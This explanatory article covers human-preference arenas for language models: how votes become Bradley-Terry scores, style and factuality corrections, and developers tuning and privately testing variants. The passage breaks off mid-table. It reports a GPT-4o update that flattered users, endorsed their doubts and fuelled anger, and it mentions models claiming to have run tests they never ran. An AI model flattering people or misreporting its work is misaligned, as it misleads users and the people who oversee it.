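# Will human-preference arenas last as a way to evaluate language models, and what could replace them?

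## How does an arena turn votes into a ranking?

A human-preference arena is a website that ranks AI language models by visitors' votes. A visitor types a request, two unnamed models answer it, and the visitor picks the answer they prefer. A statistical procedure converts many thousands of these choices into a table with a score for each model. The best-known arena opened in April 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a project of LMSYS, a research group centred on the University of California, Berkeley. Its founders turned it into a company in April 2025, with the legal name Arena Intelligence Inc. and the brand LMArena (McKay, *Chatbot Arena Rebrands as LMArena, Becomes a Company*). In January 2026 the company shortened the brand to Arena because it felt it had outgrown the "LM".

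When the site opened, developers mostly compared models on fixed sets of questions with known answers, such as MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions) and GSM-8K (school mathematics problems). These tests are cheap to run and anyone can repeat them. But copies of the questions tend to end up in the text on which developers train their next models. A model can then do well because it has already seen the answers, a problem called contamination. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) add in *Chatbot Arena*, the platform's main technical paper, that such questions are not open-ended, and that for many complex tasks a definitive right answer is hard or impossible to establish. A request to make an email less stiff, for example, has no single right answer.

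Teams were releasing new chat models every week after the success of ChatGPT, and Zheng, Sheng and colleagues (2023), in their launch announcement, *Chatbot Arena*, saw no good way to grade the replies by program. They wanted a system that could rank many models in a single order without testing every possible pair, and could place a new model after a fairly small number of trials. They borrowed a method long used in chess that does this. Their first table covered nine models and about 4,700 votes from roughly one week. LMSYS's own model, Vicuna-13B, came first.

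### One battle

Suppose a user asks for a short letter to a landlord about a broken boiler. The site draws two models and shows their letters side by side, labelled only A and B. The user can vote for A or B, call it a tie, or declare both bad. A user who can't decide can send a follow-up, such as "make it firmer", and both models reply again. A comparison that ends in a vote is called a battle. After the vote, the site reveals both models' names and, as Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode* explains, draws two new models for the next prompt.

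Arenas ask voters to choose between two answers rather than mark each out of ten. Chiang and colleagues reasoned that a large crowd will never share one marking standard, but nearly anyone can say which of two draft letters they would rather send.

Only blind votes count toward the rankings. The site also lets people chat with a model they have picked by name, or compare two named models, but Arena's *FAQ* excludes votes from those modes. In blind votes, users can still try to identify a model, for example by asking who made it. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* describes using a language model to flag these conversations, which the site then discards (under 4% of votes in July 2025). Another filter caps the most frequently repeated prompts, which removes around 10% of votes.

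In March 2026 Arena began turning 10% of its direct-chat sessions into battles between two randomly drawn models, and since May it has counted those votes. The votes are cast mid-conversation and tend to involve longer and harder prompts. They were also biased towards the answer on the left and towards models from the same developer as the model that had written the earlier replies.

### From votes to scores

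Arena's scores come from the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking competitors who meet in pairs. It gives each competitor a single number, its strength, and it ties the chance of winning to the difference between two strengths. Writing $\xi_A$ and $\xi_B$ for the strengths of A and B:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,\xi_B - \xi_A}}$$

Equal strengths give 50%. As A pulls ahead the probability climbs towards 100% without reaching it.

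Nobody observes the strengths, so Arena has to work backwards from the votes. Any proposed set of strengths implies a probability for each recorded result. Multiply those probabilities together and the product shows how well that set accounts for the whole voting record. Maximum likelihood means choosing the set that makes the product as large as possible. (In practice a computer minimises the sum of the negative logarithms, which comes to the same thing and is ordinary logistic regression.)

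With two models, the best-fitting gap in strength is the one that predicts the observed win rate. If A beat B in 64 of 100 battles, that gap is ln(64/36), or about 0.575. With three models, there may be no set of strengths that matches every result. Suppose each pair fights 100 battles, and A beats B 64 times, B beats C 64 times, and A beats C 64 times. The first two results imply that A should beat C about 76 times, so no set of strengths can match all three. The best fit is a compromise that predicts about 60, 60 and 68 wins. It still matches each model's total number of wins exactly. A won 128 of its 200 battles, and the fitted predictions for A also add up to 128.

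Real votes look a bit like this. In the early data that Chiang and colleagues published, Mistral Medium split its battles evenly with both Claude 2.1 and one version of GPT-4, yet that version of GPT-4 beat Claude 2.1 59% of the time. Some of this is probably noise, since two of the three pairings had only a few hundred battles each. But preferences don't have to line up on a single scale, and the model assumes that they do. Chiang and colleagues point out that even where this assumption fails, the fit settles on a stable best summary of the votes, and one can still compute valid error bars for it. The score therefore still works as an average over opponents, but the predicted result for any particular pair may be wrong.

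The raw strengths are small numbers around zero, and only the gaps between them mean anything, since adding the same amount to every strength changes no prediction. So the site rescales them to look like chess ratings. Arena describes this as multiplying by 400 and adding 1,000, and calls it "purely cosmetic". There is a trap here for anyone redoing the sums. The multiplier of 400 belongs to strengths measured in powers of ten, as in the curve Zheng and colleagues used at the launch. For the formula above, with its $e$, the multiplier is 400 divided by ln 10, about 174. In terms of the published Arena scores, $R$:

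$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

For a 100-point lead, the exponent is −0.25. Ten to that power is about 0.56, and 1/1.56 is about 0.64, so the higher-rated model should win about 64% of decisive battles.

| Lead in Arena score | Predicted share of wins |
|---|---|
| 10 | 51% |
| 50 | 57% |
| 100 | 64% |
| 200 | 76% |
| 400 | 91% |

Strictly, the 64% is an average score and not a share of wins, because LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023), the post that introduced the present method, counts a tie as half a win and half a loss. If a fifth of battles were ties, a model with a 100-point lead would win 54%, lose 26% and tie the rest, so it would win a little over 67% of the battles that weren't ties. Comparative scores also leave out the fact that voters found both answers bad, since they measure only the gaps between models. If every model on the site became twice as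 useful, those gaps could stay exactly the same.

Because the fit is a logistic regression, Arena can add terms to it. To correct for the left-hand bias, it adds a term that equals 1 in the affected battles. If the left answer wins 52% of the time between otherwise equal models, that term accounts for the extra two percentage points, so they don't affect the models' estimated strengths. Style control corrects for an answer's length and formatting in the same way.

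### Why the score is not chess Elo

People still call these numbers Elo ratings, after the chess system. The site used Elo at first, and an LMArena FAQ still described the scores that way after the method had changed. Both methods use the same formula for the chance of winning, but they calculate the ratings differently.

Chess Elo updates after every game. A player gains $K \times (S - E)$ points, where $S$ is the result (1 for a win, 0 for a loss), $E$ is the result expected from the ratings, and $K$ sets how fast ratings move. With $K$ at 32, a player rated 100 points above an opponent gains about 11.5 points for a win and loses about 20.5 for a loss. Because ratings update one game at a time, recent games count more than old ones, which suits human players, who improve and decline. The same games in a different order also produce different ratings.

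This was a nuisance for rating language models. LMSYS found that the ratings fluctuated too much and tried tuning $K$. It then began shuffling the voting record 1,000 times and computing Elo scores on each shuffle, which steadied the scores but left the error bars too wide. In December 2023, with 130,000 votes, it switched to Bradley-Terry. LMSYS explained that it has the complete record of every battle, so it doesn't need a method that works one game at a time, and that a released model, unlike a chess player, mostly stays the same.

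A company can alter a model it hosts on its own servers without notice. LMSYS had been pooling votes for two versions of GPT-4, from March and June 2023. When it separated them for the new method, the March version scored 1201 and the June version 1152. LMSYS offered three possible explanations: users preferred the March version, the mix of users had shifted over the summer, or the March version had never faced the newer competition. To find out, it put the March version back into battles. Arena still treats dated versions of a model as separate entrants where it can.

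### Error bars and the choice of pairs

A score from a finite number of votes is an estimate, so the leaderboard shows a margin of error next to it. One way to calculate the margin is the bootstrap, which repeatedly draws a new set of votes at random from the old set, recomputes the scores, and measures how much they vary. Another is a formula that computes the spread directly. Chiang and colleagues preferred the formula based on simulations. The public leaderboard kept using the bootstrap until July 2025, when Arena switched to a formula of this kind after checking that the two methods gave closely matching intervals and that the formula took a fraction of the computation.

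If a new model has faced only one opponent, which is equally strong and has a well-known score, its 95% interval is roughly 22 points either way after 1,000 battles without ties, and about 7 after 10,000. Halving the margin takes four times as many votes. Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, requires at least 1,000 votes before a model can appear on the leaderboard, though most models collect more.

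Arena turns the intervals into a range of possible ranks, which it calls the rank spread. A model's best possible rank is one plus the number of models whose whole interval lies above its own. Its worst possible rank is one plus the number of other models whose interval reaches above the bottom of its own. So if X stands at 1502–1518, Y at 1494–1506 and Z at 1475–1485, X and Y could each be first or second, and Z is third. The leaderboard also shows a single rank without ties, which is the number people quote. The spread can be very wide: in Chiang and colleagues' analysis of about 214,000 votes, GPT-4 Turbo was clearly first, while Mixtral 8x7B could have been anywhere from 4th to 18th.

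Votes are scarce, so it matters which models the site pairs. A battle between a very strong and a very weak model reveals little because the result is easy to predict. Chiang and colleagues devised a rule that favours the pair whose error bar would shrink most with one more vote. In a simulation based on real votes, random pairing needed 54% more battles than the rule to estimate the win rates between models to a given precision, but only 5% more to estimate the scores that the public sees.

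The site has chosen models for battles as much to suit its visitors as for statistical reasons. An older LMArena policy gave a new model five times the ordinary weight in the draw until it had 3,000 votes, and gave the top ten models three times the weight. LMArena justified this partly by saying that people come to try the newest and best models. In April 2026, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* still named new and leading models as candidates for extra battles. The current policy describes the chance of drawing a public model as "typically uniform", with adjustments for the integrity of the leaderboard and for user experience. At least one model in every battle must be public, but the other may be an unreleased model under a code name, which is known as pre-release testing.

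Some pairs of language models meet less often than others, so Arena gives their battles more weight when it fits the scores. The weighting matters because the Bradley-Terry model is an approximation, and a language model's score can depend on which opponents it faces. If Bradley-Terry were exactly right, any mix of opponents would lead to the same scores in the long run, and the weighting would hardly matter. Arena says the weighting keeps scores unbiased however it chooses the pairs. It also reports that the weighting widens the confidence intervals, since a few rare battles now count for a lot.

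LMArena has published its ranking code as Arena-Rank, a free package that fits the Bradley-Terry model, applies the weights and style terms, and computes the intervals. It is more than thirty times faster than the code it replaced. Anyone can run it on the votes LMArena releases. Because those are only a fraction of the total, outsiders can check the method but can't recompute the current leaderboard.

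### Growth, and other arenas

The site had 240,000 votes from about 90,000 users by January 2024, and later that year LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy* reported over 800,000 votes. On 22 November 2026, the text leaderboard alone had 9,241,799 votes and 427 models (Arena, 2026). Gemini 4 Carbon led with a score of 1,527, and Gemini 4 Argon followed with 1,520. That gap predicts that Carbon would win 51 of 100 matchups against Argon. In 2026, Arena reported more than 82 million votes and over 10 million monthly users across all its modes.

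Besides chat, Arena now has separate leaderboards for building web pages, searching the web, reading documents, understanding images, and making or editing images and video. The text leaderboard has subdivisions by occupation and one for the 5.5% of prompts that Arena classes as expert-level. The voting rules have varied. The video arena began on the chat service Discord, where bystanders could vote on the results of someone else's prompt. Since it moved to the main website, only the person who wrote the prompt votes. One of the newest leaderboards, for agents that carry out tasks in many steps, uses signals from users' behaviour as well as votes.

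Other arenas keep the blind comparison but change other parts of the process. NVIDIA's *Arena* describes an in-house version in which annotators, rather than the public, compare two anonymous models' outputs on the same input, judging, for example, which caption reads better. It rates the models with Glicko-2, a relative of Elo that tracks how uncertain each rating is. LLM Stats' *How we measure AI* describes a public site that collects blind votes from 200,000 users and presents them alongside more than 200 fixed tests that it reruns itself. Potato, a tool that research groups can host themselves, doesn't limit the comparison to two models. In Potato's *Model Arena*, every model on the list answers at once and the person picks the best. With five models, one click gives the chosen model four wins but doesn't show how the other four compare.

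### The original case for arenas

The argument for trusting arena rankings rests first on fresh prompts. Users write their own, so there is no fixed question set to leak. LMArena put the share of new prompts at around 70% each month and concluded that no model could "predict and plan for" its test. That conclusion is too strong, if only because about 30% of prompts are not new. Fresh prompts stop a model from reciting memorised answers, but a developer can still learn what sort of answer the crowd tends to like.

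Blind voting prevents a famous name from swaying voters. LMArena argues that because voters are unpaid, they vote out of real interest, on questions they wanted answered.

Chiang and colleagues sorted an arena's prompts by topic and found about 600 clusters, from poetry to SQL queries, the largest holding only 1% of the total. They also tested whether the prompts could separate a strong model from a weaker one. GPT-4 beat Llama 2 70B 97% of the time on requests to program a game in Python and 53% of the time on film recommendations. The exact figures deserve little weight, because they come from 30 prompts per topic and the judge was GPT-4 Turbo, a close relative of GPT-4. But the contrast between topics is large enough to believe, and it means that an arena's power to tell models apart depends on what its users ask. Chiang and colleagues also found that the crowd's votes agreed with expert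 judgments in 73% to 83% of cases.

They acknowledged that the voters were probably mainly hobbyists and researchers keen to try the latest models. These users' prompts, typed into a chat window, may not reflect how people use language models at work or in specialised fields. English made up 77% of the conversations. The votes measured how helpful an answer seemed, and the study did not cover safety.

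## What do crowd votes measure, and what do they miss?

Voters don't have to explain their votes, so the site records the same click whether they chose a response for its usefulness, presentation or correctness. In the example of the two letters to the landlord, a tenant might prefer one because they expect it to get the boiler mended, because it is tidy and pleasant to read, or because it gets the law right. Some of these qualities are harder to judge than others. A voter can see the layout at a glance, but checking the law takes knowledge or time, and the tenant only finds out whether the letter worked days after sending it, when the vote has already been cast.

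### Style control

In August 2024, OpenAI's small model GPT-4o mini ranked level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet on Chatbot Arena and ten places above Claude 3 Opus. These rankings didn't match many users' experience. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced style control to find out how much the length and formatting of answers contributed to the rankings.

Style control makes this correction in the regression that produces the scores. In the plain Bradley-Terry model, the logarithm of the odds that A beats B is the difference between their strengths. Style control adds a term for each of four features of the answers: length in tokens (words or pieces of words) and the numbers of headings, lists and bold phrases.

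$$\ln\frac{P(A \text{ beats } B)}{P(B \text{ beats } A)} = \xi_A - \xi_B + \gamma_1 z_1 + \gamma_2 z_2 + \gamma_3 z_3 + \gamma_4 z_4$$

Each $z$ measures how much the two answers differ on one feature, and each $\gamma$ measures how strongly that difference is associated with winning. For length, the calculation starts from the difference divided by the sum, $(L_A - L_B)/(L_A + L_B)$. A 20-token difference therefore gives 0.33 when the answers are 40 and 20 tokens long, but only 0.02 when they are 520 and 500. LMSYS then expresses all four features in standard deviations so that their coefficients are comparable.

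The computer fits the strengths and the style coefficients together, from the same votes. It can separate them because the same model writes longer answers than its opponent in some battles and shorter ones in others. If models tend to win more when they write more, the length coefficient goes up and accounts for those extra wins in place of the strengths. The leaderboard shows only the strengths, so a style-controlled score estimates how a model would do against opponents whose answers had the same length and formatting as its own.

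Length had by far the largest coefficient, 0.249. If two models were equally strong, the one whose answer was one standard deviation longer would win about 56% of the time, equivalent to a lead of about 43 points in Arena score. The coefficients for lists, headings and bold text were 0.031, 0.024 and 0.019. When LMSYS left length out of the regression, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111. Long answers tend to contain more lists, so without length in the regression, some of its effect was attributed to lists.

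Some ranks in the overall table moved a long way:

| Model | No correction | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

For Claude 3 Opus, plain formatting seems to have cost more places than short answers did.

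In April 2025, Arena tried adding emoji and tone to the style features it corrects for, using a language model to sort answers from "very negative" to "very positive". Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Very negative answers also beat neutral ones, 54% of the time, which Arena attributed to users who ask the chatbot to insult them. Correcting for emoji and tone lowered the rankings of Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick and raised that of Claude 3.7. *RSI Arena* (2026), which describes a separate arena that applies the same kind of correction, reports that the corrected ranking has been Arena's default view since May 2025. In August 2025, Arena noticed that style had different effects on its search leaderboard and returned that leaderboard to the uncorrected model while it studied them.

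None of this establishes that style *causes* votes. LMSYS pointed out that a model that reasons step by step will write a longer answer and is also more likely to get it right. Correcting for length then removes some of the credit for being right.

The best test so far of whether correcting for style helps comes from Compar:IA, the French government's arena. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) analysed about 137,000 decisive votes on 116 models. They corrected first for formatting alone, then also for length, readability, vocabulary and sentence structure. The fuller correction moved 36 models by ten places or more. Neither correction brought the ranking closer to the Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges many benchmarks and doesn't depend on votes. For the 38 models that appear in both, the rank correlation was 0.72 for the raw ranking, 0.70 after the formatting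 correction and 0.64 after the full one. The small drop from the formatting correction could easily be chance, but the correlation should have risen if style were only a distraction.

Adjusting for style can greatly change a model's rank. On Compar:IA's live leaderboard in July 2026, switching on the site's own style control moved GPT-5.3 from 47th to 1st and Mistral Medium from 2nd to 28th. Many people would find the style-controlled ranking more believable, but Zilinskas and colleagues note that this belief rests on other evaluations and prior expectations. They recommend publishing both rankings side by side. Testing which is more accurate would require varying the presentation of answers while keeping their content fixed.

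### Can voters tell when an answer is wrong?

Maths questions allow a fairly clean check on crowd votes, since many have one right answer. In *Who Defines "Best"?*, Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026) took maths prompts from a public release of Arena votes, had two language models mark the answers, and kept the 2,143 battles on which the markers agreed. In the 23% of these battles where only one answer was right, voters chose it 74% of the time. That is far better than chance, but voters could in principle have checked the working, and their mistakes clustered where checking is tedious, as with discounts, taxes, square roots and long formulas. When both answers were right, voters still picked a winner 56% of the time.

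Over a broader range of prompts, Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026), in *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, estimated how much accuracy counts compared with style. They used 128,317 English-language battles from 2024 and 2025, and a language model scored every answer for accuracy from 0 to 10. Accuracy had the largest effect of anything they measured, but most of that effect comes from voters rejecting bad answers. With style held equal, an answer scored 7 beats one scored 3 about 73% of the time, but a perfect 10 beats a 7 only 57% of the time. Those three points are one standard deviation in accuracy, and an answer one standard deviation *longer* wins 60% of the time. A developer whose answers are already mostly right would therefore win slightly more votes by making them longer than by removing the remaining errors.

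Fradkin and colleagues also estimate that 16% of users give accuracy no weight at all. That figure is shakier. It depends on an assumption that nobody prefers a less accurate answer, and some of the apparent indifference may come from mistakes by the language model that did the scoring. (LLM judges have their own taste for length and formatting.)

The problem is worse for search, because an answer with links looks as though someone has already checked it. Arena's search section opened in March 2025. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected about 24,000 conversations and 12,000 votes there in seven weeks, and added the number of citations to the Bradley-Terry regression, just as style control adds length. Answers with more citations tended to win more often. For about 800 conversations, the researchers then had a language model split each answer into claims, open the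 page cited for each claim, and decide whether the page supported the claim, contradicted it or was unrelated to it.

Supporting citations had a coefficient of 0.29 and irrelevant ones had nearly the same, 0.27, while contradicting citations had no significant effect. Voters apparently reward the presence of a link and seldom follow it. The finding is a correlation, and answers with many loosely relevant links may also have been better in other ways. But it is hard to see why careful readers would value an irrelevant source almost as much as a relevant one. Miroyan and colleagues found that in some of these cases the model had cited a page on a related topic or drawn an inference that the page didn't quite support, which a voter would notice only by reading the page.

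Some voters reject the facts. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) describes a user who asked about the safety of COVID vaccines and regarded the correct replies as propaganda. Of the 50 conversations the study checked, only 12 contained factual claims, and 9 of those had at least one error. In two cases, the user picked the option with the most mistakes. The sample is small, but it suggests that much of ordinary chat involves no facts to check.

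### Arena's factuality audit

Arena now accepts that votes measure correctness poorly. On 14 July 2026, it introduced a ranking that combines votes with fact-checking for both its text and search leaderboards, according to its *Product Changelog* (2026).

Arena draws battles at random and breaks each answer into single claims. It keeps claims that are objective, unambiguous and possible to check on the web, such as "The current president of the US is 82 years old", and drops those that aren't, such as "The current president is doing a good job". A group of search agents (language models that can look things up) then investigates each claim and estimates the probability that it is true. Arena adjusts these probabilities using claims already verified as true or false, so that about nine in ten claims given a 90% chance should be true.

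The next step turns the probabilities into something like a vote. Let $\bar p_A$ and $\bar p_B$ be the average probabilities for the claims in each answer. The factual result of the battle is then a number between 0 and 1:

$$y = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\bar p_A - \bar p_B)/\tau}}$$

Equally truthful answers give 0.5, a tie, and a wider gap in truthfulness gives a clearer win. The constant $\tau$ sets how quickly a gap becomes a win, and Arena chose it so that these results vary as much as human votes do. If only one answer makes checkable claims, the battle is a tie when those claims are true overall and a loss for that answer when they are false, so a model never loses on facts by making no checkable claims. If neither answer makes any, only the human vote counts.

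Arena then fits a single set of strengths to both kinds of result, with what it calls a composite Bradley-Terry model. Ordinary fitting minimises one loss, the sum of negative logarithms described earlier. The composite version minimises a weighted mixture of two:

$$\text{loss} = (1 - w)\,\text{loss}_{\text{votes}} + w\,\text{loss}_{\text{facts}} + \text{a small penalty on extreme strengths}$$

At $w = 0$ this is the ordinary ranking, and at $w = 1$ votes no longer matter. The default is $w = 0.25$. Suppose there are only two models, and A wins 60% of the votes but averages 40% on facts. Ignoring the small penalty, the fit treats A as if it had won 55% of its battles (three quarters of 60 plus one quarter of 40), and its lead shrinks from about 70 points to about 35. A model that people strongly prefer can thus be somewhat less truthful and keep its lead. Among the top models, though, the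 vote gaps are so small that a 25% weight can easily change the order. For example, a model with a seven-point lead loses it if its average on facts falls below about 47%.

The audit covered over 2 million claims. About 1.3 million came from some 130,000 battles in Text Arena, and the rest came from about 40,000 search battles. At least one answer contained a checkable claim in 76% of the text battles and 88% of the search battles. In Text Arena, 87% of claims were true, compared with 89% in search. Text answers averaged five claims each, so there were roughly two false claims for every three answers. Models did best on mathematics and worst on legal and government questions.

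Factuality and human-preference scores had only a weak positive correlation. Most of the models voters liked best lost points as factuality was given more weight. OpenAI's GPT and xAI's Grok models generally held steady or gained, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini models held steady or fell, and Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 and Baidu's Ernie 5.1 fell sharply. Preference scores have risen over time for nearly every developer, but Arena found that only OpenAI's flagship models had also become steadily more factual. Google's most factual models were still the Gemini 2.5 series from 2025.

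This is easier to reconcile with the finding that accuracy matters most to voters once we separate answers from models. In the data that Fradkin and colleagues used, differences between models made up only 9% of the variation in accuracy, and the rest was between answers by the same model. Because every model gives some good answers and some bad ones, voters can punish every bad answer they see and still produce a ranking that is a poor guide to which model is more truthful. The two studies also measure different things. For example, a wrong step in a proof would lower an accuracy score but might contain no claim that anyone could look up.

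The fact-checking has limits too. Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* (2026) calls it "very pedantic" and gives this as a reason for keeping its weight well below 100%, since a long answer that is 90% true is often more helpful than a short one that is entirely true. The check also leaves out false statements about the conversation itself, such as a model's claim to have run tests it never ran. At launch, the new ranking was off by default, and visitors had to find it under the leaderboard's filters.

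### Usefulness, and the trouble with approval

A correct answer may not help the person who reads it, and people often misjudge which answers will. *A Good Plan is Hard to Find* (Balepur, Shu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 126 people, who solved maths and trivia questions using step-by-step plans written by language models. For each question, participants saw two plans and said which would help more. The system then gave them one of the two at random, regardless of their choice, and recorded whether they answered correctly and how long they took. Across 4,388 attempts, people's preferences identified the more helpful plan less than 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Their preferences didn't predict what would help them personally either, since they did about as well with plans they had rejected as with plans they had chosen. They liked plans that were short and echoed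 the wording of the question, but neither quality made a plan more helpful.

Both plans in each pair were meant to lead to the right answer, so choosing between them was harder than choosing between a strong model and a weak one. But the test does put people in the same position as arena voters, who judge an answer, such as a recipe, before they have tried it.

The best-known case of user approval misleading a developer happened at OpenAI in April 2025. On 24 and 25 April the company released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. On 28 April OpenAI began to withdraw it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. OpenAI trains its models by having them write answers, scoring the answers with several reward signals, and making high-scoring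 answers more likely. For this update it had added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main signal, which had been keeping flattery down.

OpenAI's checks before release didn't stop the flattering version of GPT‑4o. The model did well on OpenAI's standard tests, but none of them measured flattery. The small number of ChatGPT users who tried the new version seemed to like it, while some of OpenAI's expert testers reported that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released it based on the users' response and later called that the wrong decision. It had already said, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

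The episode shows that many people can approve of individual answers while the model as a whole gets worse, and arenas also collect approval one answer at a time. But the signals in OpenAI's account all came from its own product, not from arena votes, so the episode is not evidence that Arena's rankings reward flattery.

Experiments suggest that people do like flattery, but only to a point. In two studies reported in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated flattering answers about 9% higher in quality than answers that didn't flatter, and trusted the flattering model more. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) compared an ordinary assistant with two flattering versions and one instructed to be objective. The ordinary assistant's average satisfaction rating was 4.41, higher than both flattering versions and well above the objective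 version's 3.76, which may mean that people's dislike of bluntness is stronger than their desire for praise.

### Is preference worth measuring anyway?

Arena defends its votes by arguing that "rewarding style is not an incorrect thing to do." A chatbot has to communicate, and a correct explanation partly fails if the reader can't follow it. The French results give this some support, because removing the effects of style didn't bring the ranking closer to independent tests of ability. Fact-checking also has limits, since about a quarter of battles in Text Arena contain no checkable claim. When someone asks for a warmer email or a name for a cat, the quality of the answer depends mostly on whether they like it. Miroyan and colleagues add that only the person who wrote a prompt knows what they wanted, which means an expert brought in later would have to guess.

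This is a good defence of votes on the email and the cat, but a much weaker one for a tax calculation or a question about medication, where the person asking usually wants the truth and would change their vote if they learned the answer was wrong. An overall ranking pools all of these prompts, along with some on which a vote means almost nothing. Jung and colleagues found over 1,000 battles in which the prompt was only a greeting such as "hi there", and voters picked a winner in 79% of them.

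Even for matters of pure taste, one ranking can't suit everyone. The average voter slightly favours an answer with a table over the same answer without one, but Fradkin and colleagues estimate that 42% of users prefer it without, and that about 46% dislike emoji. They also simulated users with the tastes they had estimated, choosing among ten models. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best choice for the average user, but another model was better for 53% of individual users.

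## Can developers tune their models and choose their entries to win?

A developer that knows what voters like can train a model to produce it. The developer can also build several versions, let voters try them all, and release the one they prefer. Arena's rules allow both. Readers of the leaderboard need to know how many points a developer can gain this way, and whether the score still applies to a model they can use.

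### Llama 4

On 5 April 2025, Meta released two Llama 4 models, Scout and Maverick, for anyone to download. In its announcement, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), Meta praised Maverick's value for money and cited a score of 1,417 on LMArena. That score came from an "experimental chat version" of Maverick, not the one people could download.

Within days, LMArena said in a statement, reproduced by Willison (2025), that Meta should have made clear that it had customised the entry "to optimize for human preference". LMArena promised to update its rules and published more than 2,000 of the model's battles. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reported that the model's answers were long and heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. This entry lost ground when Arena tried correcting for emoji and tone. LMArena then added the downloadable Maverick, which ranked 32nd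 on 12 April.

Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* pointed out that no rule specifically banned customised versions, and that Meta had put "Experimental" in the entry's name. But Meta didn't tell readers that the result did not apply to the free model. According to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*, Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later admitted that "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks.

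A rule can stop developers from listing one model and releasing another, but it is much harder to stop them from listing and releasing the same model, tuned for voters.

### Counting the private variants

Later that April, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argued in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the problem went well beyond one entry. Several of them worked at Cohere, a developer whose models were on the site, so they had an interest in the outcome. They say they started investigating because one of Cohere's models seemed to get few battles. When they asked the organisers about it in November 2024, they learned that some developers were testing several unreleased variants at once.

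Their audit covers 2 million battles, 243 models and 42 developers from January 2024 to April 2025. Most of the data came from public records, but LMArena leaves private models out of the battles it publishes. To count the private models, the researchers collected 5,800 battles from the live site between January and March 2025 and asked the code-named models who had made them.

| Developer | Private variants found on the main leaderboard |
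|---|---|
| Meta | 27 |
| Google | 10 |
| Amazon | 7 |
| Cohere | 4 (entered for the study) |
| OpenAI, Nvidia | 2 each |
| Alibaba, Reka, StepFun, xAI | 1 each |

Meta was privately testing 16 more models on the leaderboard for image understanding. The counts are approximate because a model can be wrong about who made it. The three months also happened to include Meta's preparations for Llama 4. The researchers found no academic lab testing privately.

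Nobody disputes that private testing was common, and LMArena celebrated "300+ pre-release tests" that April. The dispute is over which developers knew they could test privately. In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena replied that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024, that any developer could enter as many variants as the system had room for, and that large laboratories entered more because they built more. It added that, counting image models, it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January, two to three times as many as for xAI or OpenAI.

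That fairly answers the charge of a secret policy. But in the same reply, LMArena promised that a future version would "explicitly state" that all developers may test multiple variants. The option seems to have been open to all developers, though some may not have realized it.

### How much does picking the best variant add?

Suppose a developer enters 27 equally good variants, and the arena measures each with a standard error of 10 points (about what 1,200 votes would give). On average, the highest of 27 draws from a bell curve lies about 2.0 standard errors above the mean, so the top variant will score about 20 points above its true score by luck. The expected excess is about 6 points with two variants, 15 with ten, and 22 with 50, so most of the benefit comes from the first few entries.

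A difference of 20 points can move a model several places. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study of how copies of a model can shift a ranking, notes that in early 2026 the top model won only 58% of the time against the 20th. That win rate corresponds to a gap of about 56 points across 19 places.

Singh and colleagues tried a small version of this on the live site by entering two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, an image-understanding model. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models between them. LMArena objected, correctly, that the margins of error overlapped. Each score had a standard error of about 11, so a 17-point gap between identical copies is unremarkable. But a developer can exploit this kind of noise by publishing only the higher score.

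Singh and colleagues also simulated larger numbers of variants. They put the gain at about 50 points for 20 variants in one passage and about 100 points for 10 in another. LMArena rejected such figures in a technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, complaining that the original simulation simply drew scores from a bell curve whose width the researchers had chosen. LMArena's own simulation started from real arena data, used identical variants, and found an excess of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes. The bell-curve calculation gives about 14 for the same case if there are no ties, so LMArena's figure is believable.

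LMArena's second argument is that the excess disappears after release, because the earlier luck doesn't affect new votes. This is right in the long run, but if the arena pools old and new votes, the excess shrinks only gradually as new votes come in. Suppose a developer tests 27 equal variants with 3,000 votes each, and the winner starts out about 13 points too high. After 2,000 new votes, the old ones still make up three fifths of the total, and about 8 points of the excess remain. For comparison, first and second place on the text leaderboard were 7 points apart in November 2026. Discarding the votes used for selection would remove the whole bias at once, but the arena would then have to wait for new ones.

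#### When the variants really differ

Real variants are rarely identical. A developer finishing a model may have one version that writes warmly, another that is better at code, and a third that was trained for longer. The highest score then reflects both luck and real differences in how much voters like the variants. The table shows how much each is expected to contribute to the highest score among 27 variants, again with a standard error of 10. The first column is the standard deviation of the variants' true scores.

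| True spread among variants | Apparent lead of the best over the average | Lost with fresh votes | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| 10 | 28 | 14 | 14 |
| 20 | 45 | 9 | 36 |

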